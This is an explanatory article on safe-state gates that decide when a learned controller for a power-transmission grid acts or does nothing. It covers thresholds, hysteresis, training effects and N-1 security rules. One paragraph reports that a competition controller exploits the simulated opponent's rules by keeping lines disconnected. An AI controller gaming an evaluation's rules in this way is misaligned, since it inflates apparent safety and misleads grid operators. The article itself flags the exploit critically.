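# When a learned controller should do nothing: safe-state gates in power grids and other critical infrastructure

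## What a safe-state gate does, and how a power grid fails

A safe-state gate is a check that runs before a learned controller, which is a controller whose choices come from training rather than hand-written rules. At each time step, the gate classifies the system as safe or unsafe. If the system is classified as safe, the controller does nothing. Otherwise, it picks an action. Researchers have built most of these gates for electricity transmission networks, which carry power over long distances at high voltage, so most of the evidence comes from power grids.

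On a grid the usual test concerns overheating. The loading of a line, written ρ, is the current on the line divided by its thermal limit, the most current it can carry without getting too hot. A line at 0.6 has room to spare and a line at 1.0 has none. The maximum loading, ρ_max, is the loading of the most heavily loaded line in the whole grid. The gate that Dogoulis and Cordy (2026), in *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, define comes to two lines:

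> hₜ = 1 if ρ_max at time t is at least δ; otherwise hₜ = 0
>
> action at time t = the agent's choice if hₜ = 1; the do-nothing action if hₜ = 0

The rule compares the highest loading anywhere in the grid with a fixed activation threshold, δ. If the loading is at or above δ, there is a hazard (h = 1) and the learned agent acts. Otherwise, the agent leaves the grid as it is for the next time step. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (De Mol, Viebahn and colleagues, 2025), which has two co-authors at the Dutch grid operator TenneT, uses the same rule with δ at 0.95 and calls it a gate. Using a different definition of "safe" requires changing only the first line of the rule.

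The agent doesn't decide at every step because, according to Dogoulis and Cordy, the best action far from the limits is often no action, while the quality of the choice matters a great deal near an overload. One of their test grids, with 36 substations, offers 66,978 possible actions, so it makes sense to search them when the choice matters. Even when the gate has not called the agent, fixed rules in de Mol and colleagues' set-up keep reconnecting lines that have dropped out and, in the small hours, return the grid to its original layout.

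### Flows, limits and cascades

Electricity spreads over all the available paths in proportions set by physics, so nobody can send power from a particular generator to a particular town. *Design and implementation of an environment* (Lerousseau, 2018), a report on the first simulator for this line of research, describes the flows as a function of the injections (what every generator feeds in and every consumer draws) and the topology (what connects to what). An operator who wants less current on one line has to change the injections or the topology.

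Current heats a line, and a hot line expands and sags. Air insulates the line from whatever is below it, so if the line sags too close, electricity can arc across the gap. If the line gets hotter still, it can melt. According to Lerousseau, replacing a line on the very-high-voltage network takes several weeks and can cost millions of euros. Protection equipment therefore disconnects ("trips") a line that stays over its limit. This saves the line, but the power it carried shifts to other lines.

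Where that power goes can be estimated with a standard linear formula, which Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026), in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*, use to screen actions quickly. If line B drops out, then

> new flow on line A = old flow on A + L × old flow on B

where L depends only on the layout of the network and the electrical properties of its lines. (The formula ignores losses and voltage changes, so they check the candidates it suggests with a full simulation.) Take the simplest possible case, three identical lines side by side that carry all the power to a city, each loaded to 0.70. A storm takes one out. For each of the other two L is one half, and the loading becomes 0.70 + 0.35 = 1.05. If nobody relieves them within minutes, the protection trips both and the city goes dark, although no line was anywhere near its limit when the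 storm arrived. A gate with a threshold of 0.95 would have kept the agent idle right up to that moment.

A real grid is a mesh, so the displaced flow spreads unevenly over many lines, but the mechanism is the same. One line trips and overloads a neighbour, the neighbour trips, and the remaining lines take on the load of both. Engineers call this a cascading failure, and it ends in a blackout.

### Switching and redispatch

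Changing the topology is the cheap way to move a flow, because the operator already owns the switches and using them costs almost nothing. An operator can take a whole line in or out of service, or rearrange the connections inside a substation. A substation contains two or more busbars, metal conductors to which lines, generators and consumers attach. While the busbars are coupled, everything in the substation meets at one electrical point. Moving some elements to a separate busbar splits that point in two and pushes current onto other routes. Lerousseau reports that such splits make up most of the manual interventions at RTE, the French transmission operator. Dispatchers there seldom disconnect lines except for maintenance, because every missing line lowers the capacity of the grid.

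Changing the injections costs money. In redispatch, the operator orders one power plant to produce less and another to produce more, and it must pay for this because the plants belong to other companies. Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025) still describe redispatch as the most common and best documented remedy for congestion in their survey of the field, *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*. Topology changes have received less attention because there are too many options to search. A substation with two busbars and n elements has 2ⁿ⁻¹ distinct arrangements, including unusable ones. De Mol and colleagues count 178 single topology actions on a test grid with 14 substations, and those actions combine into about 390 billion topologies.

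That number is the main argument for a learned agent.

### Learned agents

Most of these agents come from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. At each step the agent receives the state, a snapshot of loadings, connections, generation and demand. It picks an action, and a reward comes back, a number that scores the result. De Mol and colleagues, for example, reward the squared distance between each line's flow and its limit, so that a grid with more slack scores higher. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions, usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected value of

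> r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Other agents learn by imitation: they copy an expert, which is often a slow program that tries out actions in simulation. Human dispatchers would be the obvious people to copy, but Lerousseau found that RTE's records of their actions did not include the reasons for them.

A gate makes it harder to assign rewards to actions, since the agent may act once and then sit idle for hours. Dogoulis and Cordy add up the discounted rewards over the idle stretch and credit the total to the agent's last action. If k steps pass between one call to the agent and the next, rewards after the second call are discounted by a further factor of γᵏ. A decision problem with uneven gaps between decisions is called a semi-Markov decision process. When every calm step earns a reward, an action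 that keeps the grid calm for a day therefore scores far higher than one that keeps it calm for ten minutes.

### The simulator and its rules

Nearly all of this training and testing takes place in Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from RTE that advances in five-minute steps. The simulator handles voltage control and balances generation and demand, while the agent tries to keep the lines within their limits. The rules that matter for a gate are about time, and they differ between set-ups. By default, a line trips at once at 2.0 times its limit, according to Grid2Op's *Parameters*, the official list of settings. The 2026 competition also used 2.0, but the 14-substation grid in *Exploring grid topology reconfiguration using a simple deep reinforcement learning approach* (2020) used 1.5, a figure that is often cited.

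| Rule | Grid2Op default | 14-substation study, 2020 | 2026 competition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overload tolerated before a trip | 2 steps | 2 steps | 3 steps |
| Immediate trip above | 2.0 × limit | 1.5 × limit | 2.0 × limit |
| Substations the agent may change per step | 1 | 1 | 1 in each of 3 regions |
| Wait before changing the same substation again | none | 3 steps | 3 steps |

By default, a line that has tripped stays out for ten steps, or 50 minutes. An agent that is called only when a line's loading passes 1.0 has about ten minutes to act. It can rearrange one substation per step, and in many set-ups it must then wait 15 minutes before changing that substation again. An agent called at 0.95 may have longer, depending on how fast the loading climbs.

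The simulation run, or episode, ends immediately if some demand goes unserved, a generator loses its connection, switching isolates part of the grid as an island, or the power-flow calculation finds no solution. Each of these counts as a blackout.

RTE built the simulator for a series of competitions, "Learning to Run a Power Network" (L2RPN). The first, in 2019, used a 14-substation grid and allowed only topology actions. One of its two winning entries had a "warning flag", a safe-state gate that skipped the agent and did nothing while every line stayed below a set loading. Van der Sar and colleagues write that every later solution adopted such a threshold. The 2020 competitions moved to 36 and then 118 substations and added an opponent, a simulated adversary that disconnects lines without warning. In 2021 agents could also raise an alarm to a human operator, and the 2022 and 2023 editions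 shifted the energy mix towards wind and solar power.

The entry by Krame Kadurha and colleagues in the 2026 edition, L2RPN AI4RealNet, gives an idea of how much a controller can improve on inaction. In the team's own simulations of 764 weeks, their controller survived 706, while one that never acted survived 152. In the competition's final test, theirs survived 189 of 208 weeks and ranked among the top five. It has no learned decision rule, and instead generates candidate actions by optimization and compares them in short simulations. The team found no detectable improvement from adding learned parts, though they warn against treating this as a verdict on learned control in general. A gate works the same way whether or not the controller is learned.

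I would be wary of reading such survival counts as a measure of safety on a real grid. The opponent in that competition cancels an attack if one of its target lines in the region is already out of service, which a storm would not do. The controller exploits this rule by keeping one such line disconnected in each region. Without that tactic it completed 679 of the 764 weeks, so most of the result does not depend on it.

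### Two meanings of "safe state"

Engineers used the phrase "safe state" long before anyone applied neural networks to power grids, and they mean something else by it. The usage comes from IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems. IEC's *Functional Safety of Electrical/Electronic/Programmable Electronic Safety-Related Systems* (1997), an early text of its definitions, defines a safe state as the "state of the EUC when safety is achieved", where EUC is the equipment under control and safety is freedom from unacceptable risk. That definition is broad enough to cover almost anything. IEC 61511, the sister standard for process plants such as refineries, shows more clearly how engineers use the term. IEC (2003) requires that when a safety system detects a dangerous fault in itself, either it takes a specified action to reach or keep a safe state, or the plant keeps running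 safely while someone repairs the fault. Its example of such an action is shutting the process down. Once the safety system has put the plant in its safe state, the plant normally stays there until somebody resets it.

In this sense, a safe state is one the system moves to when something breaks. A safe-state gate instead checks whether the system is already in a safe state, and if it is, the controller should do nothing.

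The first meaning does not suit a whole grid, because switching off a grid causes a blackout, the accident operators are trying to prevent, and cuts power to hospitals, factories and people on medical equipment at home. It does suit a single line. A tripped line is harmless in itself, as the standards require, but the current it was carrying may now be overheating neighbouring lines. The IEC adds in a note to its definition that some safe states exist only as long as someone or something keeps controlling the process, which is closer to the grid's situation. A gate is safe only if the grid can do without the agent's share of that control for the next five minutes.

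As of late 2026, the agents described here have been shown to work in simulation but not in control of a live transmission grid. The industry has begun to take an interest. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reports that the US Department of Energy is funding AI tools to support operators in real time. Khan (2026), in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, reports that the American grid operator PJM held its first summit in October on applying AI to its work. For high-stakes use, *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) requires that human operators be able to audit an agent's recommendations.

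### Four answers to "safe enough to do nothing"

The disagreement over the first line of the gate goes back to the beginning. Lerousseau counted a grid as safe when no line was over its limit, and said openly that real operators are stricter: they also want the grid to withstand the loss of any one component, the N-1 criterion. Checking that would have taken too much computing, so the first simulator left it out. Researchers have since worked with four definitions of a state in which the agent may stay idle:

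- every line is below a loading threshold;
- the grid would stay within its limits after any single failure;
- a known fallback controller could still keep the grid within its limits from here on;
- the agent itself has learned that acting now is not worth it.

Which of these definitions is right depends on three things that experiments can test. The first is whether acting early helps. If it does, a gate that waits for a line to reach 0.95 wastes time the agent could have used; if it doesn't, the stricter definitions add little. The second is how much harm an unnecessary action does, whether by spending money, wearing the switches, or leaving a substation locked when the real emergency comes. If it did no harm, there would be hardly any reason to have a gate. The third is what can go wrong during a step when the agent does nothing, which is very different in the example of the three lines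 into the city than on a quiet night with every line at 0.3.

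## The first view: safe means every line is below a loading threshold

A fixed limit on line loading is the oldest and most common of the four definitions. Researchers who use it argue that an agent can do little to help when every line is below the limit, and that calling the agent anyway wastes computing time, complicates training and creates opportunities for mistakes. They seldom claim that a grid in this state could withstand whatever might happen next.

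### The case for leaving a calm grid alone

A bad switching decision can do harm for a long time, because every later decision starts from the layout it left behind. Lan, Duan and colleagues make this point about their own agent, which won the 2019 L2RPN competition, in *AI-Based Autonomous Line Flow Control via Topology Adjustment for Maximizing Time-Series ATCs* (2019). They accept that no trained agent picks a good action every time, so calling the agent less often reduces errors. Van der Sar and colleagues add that intervening often makes a healthy grid less stable.

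The results of Lan and colleagues give this some support. They tested several controllers on 200 days on a 14-substation grid and scored each day by the spare capacity left on the lines. A controller that never acted lost 91 days to blackouts. On the other 109 it averaged 4,535 points, more than any trained agent averaged on the days it survived (the best averaged 4,493). The comparison favors inaction, since those 109 days were presumably the easy ones, but it suggests that an agent has little to add on an easy day.

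Over a whole week, inaction usually ends in a blackout. *PowRL* (Chauhan, Baranwal and Basumatary, 2022) reports a survival rate of about 24% for doing nothing on the test set of a 2020 competition. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (Dorfer, Fuxjäger and colleagues, 2022) reports that doing nothing lasted for 19.2% of the time steps on the 118-substation grid of the 2022 competition. *Exploring grid topology reconfiguration using a simple deep reinforcement learning approach* reports that a fixed layout got through 297 of 1,000 simulated weeks on the smaller grid. The three figures can't be ranked because the grids and measures differ, but they fit the pattern behind the threshold gate, which is that most weeks contain some five-minute steps that need action, even though most steps don't.

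Dorfer and colleagues also measured how much computing time their agent uses. The agent adapts AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through future moves. A version with the full search took 1,714 milliseconds per step on a single processor core, compared with 8.9 milliseconds for doing nothing. The gate only has to find the largest of 186 loadings and compare it with a constant.

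Such a rule is easy to audit. After an incident, an investigator with a log of the line loadings can work out by hand whether the gate should have called the agent, without interpreting a neural network. Dorfer and colleagues built a demonstration that uses the same check to decide when to involve a person. While the grid is safe, the program only monitors it. Once a line becomes critical, the program searches for remedies and gives a ranked list to the operator, who makes the final choice. An operator is more likely to read a list that appears only when a line is close to its limit than one that appears every five minutes.

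### From the warning flag to the hazard gate

Lan and colleagues called their gate an early-warning system. At every step it simulates the result of taking no action and then computes a flag:

> warning = true if flow on line i ÷ thermal limit of line i > λ for any of the 20 lines; otherwise false

The printed formula has a "for all" sign, but according to the text, one line is enough to trigger a warning. If there is no warning, the agent does nothing. If there is one, the agent proposes its highest-scoring actions, the program simulates each of them, and the best is carried out.

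Without the flag, their trained agent lost 7 of the 200 test days. With it, the agent lost zero to two, depending on which of six thresholds from 0.85 to 0.975 they used. They entered the competition with 0.885. This is close to a direct test of the gate, but the early-warning system both changes when the agent acts and simulates more candidates before choosing, so some of the improvement may come from better choices.

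Later teams kept the rule under other names. Dorfer and colleagues call it "safe-state skipping" and treat a loading above 0.98 as critical. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control*, Manczak, Viebahn and van Hoof (2023) make it the top level of a hierarchy. The top level chooses between doing nothing and proposing a topology change, the middle level picks a substation, and the bottom level picks an arrangement for it. They used learning in the lower two levels, but the top level followed a fixed rule in every agent they built.

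*Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) describes an imitation-learning agent that uses a loading threshold of 0.90 twice. The gate calls the agent when the maximum loading is above 0.90. The program then simulates the agent's suggestions in order of preference and executes the first that brings the maximum loading back below 0.90. If none does, it does nothing. Under that basic rule, the program would reject an action that brings a line from 1.10 down to 0.93, even though the action would end the overload.

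The hazard gate of Dogoulis and Cordy, defined earlier, is the most explicit version of this view. Their experiments don't isolate its effect, because they never compare their agent with the same agent without the gate. They compare it with random actions, a learned policy that lacks their method of ranking actions by predicted risk, and exhaustive or specialised search. Their design assumes that doing nothing is often best when lines are far from their limits, but their results neither confirm nor refute this.

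### Present loading or predicted loading

The simplest gates test the loading at this moment. The gate of Lan and colleagues was already more ambitious, since it tested the loading that would follow from doing nothing, and Chauhan and colleagues took up the same idea in their agent, which led a competition leaderboard in 2022. At each step, their program does the following:

1. It simulates the do-nothing action and notes the highest loading that results.
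2. If that loading is within the threshold and the grid has its original layout, it does nothing.
3. If the loading is within the threshold but the layout has changed, it may instead take an action to restore the original.
4. If the loading is over the threshold, it executes the learned agent's choice and reconnects a line where possible.

Chauhan and colleagues warn that performance depends on the threshold. They advise lowering the threshold when an opponent attacks the grid heavily, so that the agent acts more often. They also built a threshold into the reward, which is 2 − ρ_max below 0.95 and 2 − 2ρ_max from 0.95 up. When ρ_max rises from just under 0.95 to just over it, the reward for that step falls from about 1.05 to 0.10. This gives the agent a strong incentive to bring the loading back to the range where the gate can leave the grid alone.

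An example makes the difference clearer. Suppose the activation threshold is 0.95, and the controller may return the grid to its original layout below a revert threshold of 0.80. Over half an hour the maximum loading goes up and comes down again:

| Minute | ρ_max | What the gate does | May the controller restore the layout? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.88 | Nothing | No |
| 5 | 0.93 | Nothing | No |
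| 10 | 0.96 | Calls the agent | No |
| 15 | 0.97 | Calls the agent | No |
| 20 | 0.92 | Nothing | No |
| 25 | 0.86 | Nothing | No |
| 30 | 0.79 | Nothing | Yes |

At minute 10 the agent splits a substation, but the loading keeps rising, so the gate calls the agent again five minutes later. If the rules require a three-step wait before reusing a substation, the agent has to use a different one. The second split works, and the agent is idle from minute 20.

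A gate that tests the predicted loading would have called the agent sooner. At minute 5, the busiest line is still at 0.93, but an accurate simulation of doing nothing returns 0.96, so the gate calls the agent. The agent gains five minutes, which is a lot on a grid where an overloaded line trips after about ten minutes.

The usefulness of a predictive gate depends on its forecast. The agent of Dorfer and colleagues can use simulations based on predicted demand and generation, but the accuracy of those predictions varies. The forward simulations of Krame Kadurha and colleagues leave out unannounced outages. A predictive gate therefore gives the controller more time to act when demand climbs steadily through the morning, but not when lightning takes out a line.

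Krame Kadurha and colleagues still use loading thresholds in their November 2026 controller, but in a more elaborate form. Up to 0.90, which they call the comfortable regime, the controller mostly does routine tasks such as returning power plants to their cheapest schedule. Above 0.90, it simulates ten minutes of inaction. If the peak loading stays under 1.30, the controller does nothing or makes a preventive adjustment to generation. Otherwise, it starts the full search for a remedy. A peak of 1.30 is already an overload, but the rules of that competition let a line stay overloaded for three steps before it trips.

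### Why restoring the layout needs a lower threshold

Most teams want the grid to return to its reference topology, in which each substation is a single electrical point. Dorfer and colleagues found this fully connected layout resilient and a good starting point for handling the next congestion. Their agent often can't restore it on its own, because they cut its list of actions from 72,958 to 2,000 to make training feasible, and the shorter list doesn't always include the moves that undo a substation split. A fixed rule therefore restores the layout in safe states.

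If that rule used the activation threshold, the controller could switch back and forth. Suppose the agent's splits in the example lowered the loading on the busiest line by 0.06. At minute 20 the loading is 0.92, which is below 0.95, so the controller would restore the original layout. The loading would rise to 0.98, the gate would call the agent, which would split the substations again, and the loading would fall back to about 0.92. This cycle could repeat for as long as demand stayed high. A compulsory wait between actions at the same substation would slow the cycle but not end it.

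With a revert threshold of 0.80, the controller waits until minute 30. Restoring the layout then takes the loading from 0.79 to 0.85, and the agent stays idle. In general, if undoing the agent's changes raises the maximum loading by Δ, the cycle cannot start as long as

> activation threshold − revert threshold > Δ

and the demand on the grid doesn't change much in the meantime. Engineers call such a gap hysteresis. A household thermostat works the same way: it turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21, so that the boiler doesn't start and stop every minute.

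In practice, the gap between the activation and revert thresholds is often small. Van der Sar and colleagues list nine systems with a revert threshold. Three restore the layout when loading is below 0.95, three below 0.90, one below 0.85 and two below 0.80, for a mean of 0.89. The mean activation threshold in their survey is 0.93, so the two means differ by 0.04. A gap of that size would not prevent the cycle in the example, where Δ is 0.06. Chauhan and colleagues use one threshold for both decisions, so they have no gap.

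Many designs therefore include some further safeguard:

- **Simulation first.** Many controllers simulate the return to the reference topology before carrying it out, so they can see the jump to 0.98 coming.
- **A minimum time between reversions.** Van der Sar and colleagues found this rule in the program code of Dorfer and colleagues. It limits how often the grid can change back, whatever the loading.
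- **Reversion only at night.** De Mol and colleagues restore the layout only between 3 and 6 in the morning, when demand is low, and only if a simulation keeps every line below 0.90.
- **A waiting period.** For two especially dangerous lines, Krame Kadurha and colleagues prepare a special substation arrangement when the loading reaches 0.92. They normally undo it only after the loading has stayed below 0.88 for two steps in a row.

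Under the rule that allows reverting only at night, a substation that the agent splits at seven in the morning can stay split for the next 20 hours. If the reference topology is the most robust one, as these teams assume, the grid then spends most of a day in a weaker layout because of a peak that may have lasted half an hour.

### The thresholds in use

There is no agreed value. Van der Sar and colleagues found activation thresholds from 0.6 to 1.0 and write that there is no golden rule. On average, teams chose higher thresholds for larger grids:

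| Test grid | Mean activation threshold | Median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 substations | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 36 substations | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 118 substations | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| All grids | 0.93 | 0.95 |

One plausible reason for the trend is that the gate depends on the most heavily loaded line, and a grid with 186 lines is more likely than a grid with 20 to have at least one line above 0.90 at any given time. With a threshold of 0.90, the gate on the larger grid might call the agent at nearly every step and so serve little purpose. Searching for an action also takes longer on a large grid, which is another reason to call the agent less often.

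RTE's *Source code for l2rpn_baselines.utils.gymenv_custom*, part of a public collection of starter agents, contains a working gate. At each step the program reconnects any line it can. If there is none to reconnect and the maximum loading is at most 0.90, it does nothing. Otherwise, it hands control to the agent. RTE urges users to adjust the 0.90 threshold because it is sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Some designs use more than one threshold. *HUGO* (2024), for example, has separate bands starting at 0.80, 0.85 and 0.95.

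The spread of values suggests that the threshold is not a physical boundary between safe and unsafe. Nothing changes in a line when its loading passes 0.95. The protection starts counting at 1.0, so any lower threshold is a judgement about how much time the agent needs. That judgement depends on how fast loadings rise, how many substations the agent may change at once and how good its actions are, which all differ between set-ups.

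### How the gate changes training

Because the gaps between calls to the agent are uneven, training is a semi-Markov decision process. *Winning the L2RPN Challenge* (2021) describes an agent built on this idea, SMAAC (semi-Markov afterstate actor-critic). It ranked first in one of the 2020 competitions, but Chauhan and colleagues note that it did much worse in the harder competition that followed.

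Dogoulis and Cordy follow the same approach. Written out for a gap of k steps between calls, their rule for crediting an action is:

> R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁
>
> value of the action = R + γᵏ × value of the state at the next call

In the example above, the gate calls the agent at minute 15. Suppose the loading next passes 0.95 at minute 40, five steps later, so k = 5. With γ = 0.99, the factor γᵏ is 0.99⁵ = 0.951. If every step earns a reward of 1, R is 1 + 0.99 + 0.980 + 0.970 + 0.961 = 4.90. If the grid instead stays calm for a full day, k is 288 and γᵏ falls to about 0.055, so what happens after the next call has little weight.

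The exponent k keeps the value estimate from depending on how often the gate calls the agent. Suppose the grid earns a reward of 1 at every step forever. With γ = 0.99, its value is 100, and the formula gives the same answer when calls are five steps apart: 4.90 + 0.951 × 100 = 100. If the training program instead discounted by a single factor of 0.99 per call, the value would come out at 490, even though the grid fared exactly the same.

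This can easily go wrong with RTE's code, which has four ways of reporting the reward after a calm stretch: the first, last, or largest reward, or the plain sum. None of them discounts for the skipped steps, and the code doesn't pass the number of skipped steps to the training program, so an off-the-shelf algorithm will apply one factor of γ per call.

By default, the do-nothing gate keeps only the reward from the step in which the agent acted. If the reward is positive at every step, the agent then receives one positive reward each time the gate calls it. An agent that left the grid just above the loading threshold would collect more of these rewards than one that kept it below the threshold for a day. Adding the rewards from the idle steps that follow the action removes that incentive. De Mol and colleagues do this so that the agent gets feedback on how its action affects the gate.

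### What the agent never trains on

The gate stops the agent from acting in calm states and also removes those states from the training data. Chauhan and colleagues store only steps above the threshold in the memory from which the agent learns. Dogoulis and Cordy also train a separate network to predict the loading after an action, using only states in which the gate was open.

A large part of the rule's appeal is that the agent doesn't have to learn from every step. If it did, most of its experience would come from quiet hours in which the right answer is to do nothing. Van der Sar and colleagues say the warning flag used by Lan and colleagues significantly improved training for this reason. SMAAC's training went further and, according to the survey, prioritized scenarios in which doing nothing had worked out badly.

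An agent trained only when a line is loaded above 0.95 has not trained on grids whose most heavily loaded line is at 0.85, so an operator who later lowers the threshold will be calling it in unfamiliar situations. RTE advises using the same fixed rules in training and in operation. Some teams in the survey instead train with a lower threshold than they use afterwards, because the gate then calls the agent more often and training goes faster. This is less risky than lowering the threshold after training, because the agent trains on every kind of state it will meet in use, and on some it won't. However, the agent must then also learn when to do nothing, which the gate was supposed to make unnecessary.

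The agent also cannot learn that it should have acted earlier. If splitting a substation at a loading of 0.85 would have prevented an overload an hour later, the training data contains no example of it. Whoever set the threshold has already decided how early the agent can act, often by copying a value from an earlier system.

RTE's code also discards any scenario that ends before the gate has called the agent, and starts another. This is harmless if the week was quiet, but it also removes scenarios in which the grid went from below the threshold straight to a blackout, where the gate itself was at fault. If a blackout comes later, during an idle stretch, the training program registers the end of the episode. With the default reward setting, however, only the reward from the agent's last action counts, so any penalty for the blackout is lost.

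### One number for every line

The most common complaint about the threshold is that it is the same for every line at every hour. A line at 0.94 gets the same treatment whether its loading is falling after the evening peak or climbing fast. A minor line with many alternative paths around it has the same threshold as a line whose loss would overload half a region.

Loading is measured relative to each line's own limit, so a loading of 0.95 leaves a thick line with more spare amperes than a thin one. This makes lines comparable for overheating, but it doesn't show how fast a line's loading is rising or where its current would go if it tripped.

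The usual way to handle rising and falling loadings is to test the predicted loading. SMAAC instead adds information to the agent's input. According to van der Sar and colleagues, the input marks every line with a loading above 0.9 and includes several past states, from which the agent can learn to recognise a trend. This helps the agent choose an action once the gate has activated it, but does not improve the gate's timing.

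Krame Kadurha and colleagues deal with unequal lines by making exceptions. They gave two lines whose loss would be especially dangerous their own thresholds, along with a substation arrangement they had tested in advance. If an announced maintenance outage falls within the ten-minute forecast and the simulation of doing nothing ends in a blackout, the controller also starts its full search, even when every line is below 0.90.

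These remedies are sensible, but each adds a test to a rule that was attractive mainly because it had only one. If a gate depends on a forecast, an investigator can't check it from a log of loadings alone and also needs the simulator and the forecast as it stood at the time. The special treatment of two lines works only because somebody studied that grid and identified them, and another grid would need its own study.

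The remedies also leave out unplanned outages, the event that worries operators most. Dorfer and colleagues mention in a footnote that their safe-state check could include an N-1 analysis, but the version they describe tests only the current loading. *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions* (2024) uses a rule-based expert that looks for layouts able to withstand the loss of a line. But while the maximum loading is below the threshold, the expert does nothing and doesn't run the outage simulations.

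## The second view: safe means the system would survive any single failure

Grid operators judge a grid partly by what would happen if it unexpectedly lost a line, generator or transformer, an event they call a contingency. A gate based on the N-1 criterion would keep the agent idle only while the grid is N-1 secure, meaning it could lose any one component and stay within its limits.

### Why operators prepare before anything fails

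The argument for this view is that a large overload may leave no time to respond. A line slightly over its limit heats up over minutes, so an operator or an agent can still relieve it. But suppose two identical lines feed a city, each loaded to 0.80 of its limit, and protection immediately trips any line above 1.5, as in the 14-substation study from 2020. A gate with a threshold of 0.95 keeps the agent idle. If a storm then takes out one line, the loading of the other jumps to 1.60, and it trips before the gate runs again. No agent could prevent this blackout after the storm struck. It would have had to reduce the flow on the two lines beforehand, for example by having a power plant inside the city produce more.

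Voltage on a real grid can collapse even faster, within seconds, and a control room that studies possible outages every 15 minutes can't respond in time. Operators therefore pay for security in advance. Some large blackouts began in grids that were not N-1 secure.

De Mol and colleagues likewise describe secure operation as keeping flows, voltages and frequency within limits, both now and after the loss of any single element.

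### The alert state

*The Adaptive Reliability Control System* (Dy Liacco, 1967) describes a control system for the electricity company in Cleveland that combined automatic functions, human operators and an information system. It distinguishes three operating states. In the preventive state, the grid serves all its customers without exceeding any limit, and the aim is to keep it that way. In the emergency state, something is over its limit. In the restorative state, some customers have lost power and the operator is reconnecting them.

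Fink and Carlsen (1978), in *Operating under Stress and Strain*, divided the preventive state into normal and alert, and added a state for a grid that is breaking up:

| State | All demand served? | Equipment within limits? | Enough margin for the next failure? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alert | Yes | Yes | No |
| Emergency | Yes | No | No |
| In extremis | No | No | No |
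| Restorative | No | Yes | Depends on progress |

Nobody outside the control room would notice the difference between the normal and alert states, because in both, customers have power and no line is over its limit.

European law uses nearly the same scheme. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) defines normal, alert, emergency, blackout and restoration states. In the normal state, flows and voltages are within limits, frequency is close to its standard value, and reserves are sufficient. The grid would also stay within limits after any contingency on the operator's list, once the operator had taken remedial action. In the alert state, flows and voltages are still within limits, but at least one listed contingency would break a limit even after remedial action. A lasting shortage of reserves or a lasting frequency deviation also puts a grid in this state.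 A grid with a limit already broken is in the emergency state. The United Kingdom kept these definitions after leaving the EU, in its own version of *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017).

A grid that is within its limits but not N-1 secure is in the alert state, not the normal state. A gate that tests only present loadings cannot distinguish the two states, although European operators must.

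The condition about remedial action makes the legal test looser than a plain N-1 calculation. An outage may push a line over its permanent limit as long as the line can bear the overload until a remedy the operator has prepared takes effect. A strict N-1 gate, which ignores such remedies, would call the agent in some states that are legally normal. Under the regulation, operators must also take remedial action as close to real time as they can, given how long the action needs and how urgent it is. They must restore N-1 security as soon as possible when they might not be able to respond in time after the fault, or when the disturbance could spread to neighbouring grids.

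Operators must run a contingency analysis, a computer simulation of every outage on the list, at least every 15 minutes. If the tools for this analysis are unavailable for more than 30 minutes, the grid is legally in the emergency state, even if every line is at 0.3. The designer of a gate could copy that rule by preventing the gate from reporting "safe" when the safety check itself fails.

### The North American rules

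The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the binding standards for the United States and much of Canada, uses limits instead of named states but comes to a similar result. Its *System Operating Limits Methodology for the Operations Horizon*, in force since April 2024, requires operators to consider the loss of any single generator, transmission circuit, transformer or shunt device (equipment that supports the voltage), or of one pole of a direct-current link. While everything is in service, the flow through each component should usually stay within its normal rating. After a simulated outage, the flow must stay within an emergency rating, a higher limit that the component can bear for a set time.

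If the simulation predicts a flow above the highest emergency rating, the operator has already exceeded a limit, even though nothing has failed. ReliabilityFirst's *System Operating Limits* (2023), a presentation by one of the regional bodies that oversee compliance, confirms that both present conditions and those expected after a contingency can count as an exceedance.

NERC's *Transmission Operations* requires every operator to ensure that a real-time assessment takes place at least every 30 minutes, and to start its operating plan if the assessment finds an exceedance. The assessment covers existing conditions and potential conditions after a contingency. ReliabilityFirst's *Documenting Real-time Assessment Internal Controls* (2020) stresses that the assessment is a human judgement based on what the software reports, so operators still have to make it when the software is down. NERC's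 *TOP-001-3 R13 and IRO-008-2 R4 Real Time Assessments* gives examples of how to do so, including after the complete loss of the energy management system.

NERC treats predicted trouble as less urgent than actual trouble. Operators must always report a flow that is over its rating now. They must report a predicted overload only if they haven't resolved it within 30 minutes or if it carries a confirmed risk of a cascade. A gate could make the same distinction, responding quickly to an actual overload and more slowly and carefully to a state that is merely insecure.

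### Calculating the effect of an outage

The simplest contingency analysis uses the earlier linear formula for displaced flows. When line k drops out, the flow on line l changes by D × f_k, where f_k is the flow line k was carrying and D (written L earlier) is the line outage distribution factor. D can be negative, because losing one line sometimes reduces the flow on another.

The factor comes from a thought experiment. Leave line k in place, feed an extra amount of power x into the grid at one end of it, and take the same amount out at the other end. A share a of this power travels along line k itself, and a share b travels along line l. Now choose x so that the total flow on line k is exactly x:

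> f_k + a × x = x, so x = f_k ÷ (1 − a)

All the power on line k now comes from the extra supply at one end and leaves through the extra withdrawal at the other. Line k exchanges nothing with the rest of the grid, which therefore behaves as if the line were gone. The flow on line l has risen by b × x, which gives

> D = b ÷ (1 − a)

With two identical parallel lines, each line carries half of the extra power, so a and b are 1/2 and D is 1. With three, a and b are 1/3 and D is 1/2. If line k is the only connection between two parts of the grid, all the extra power flows through it, so a is 1 and the formula divides by zero. No other line can take over the flow, and the outage splits the grid in two.

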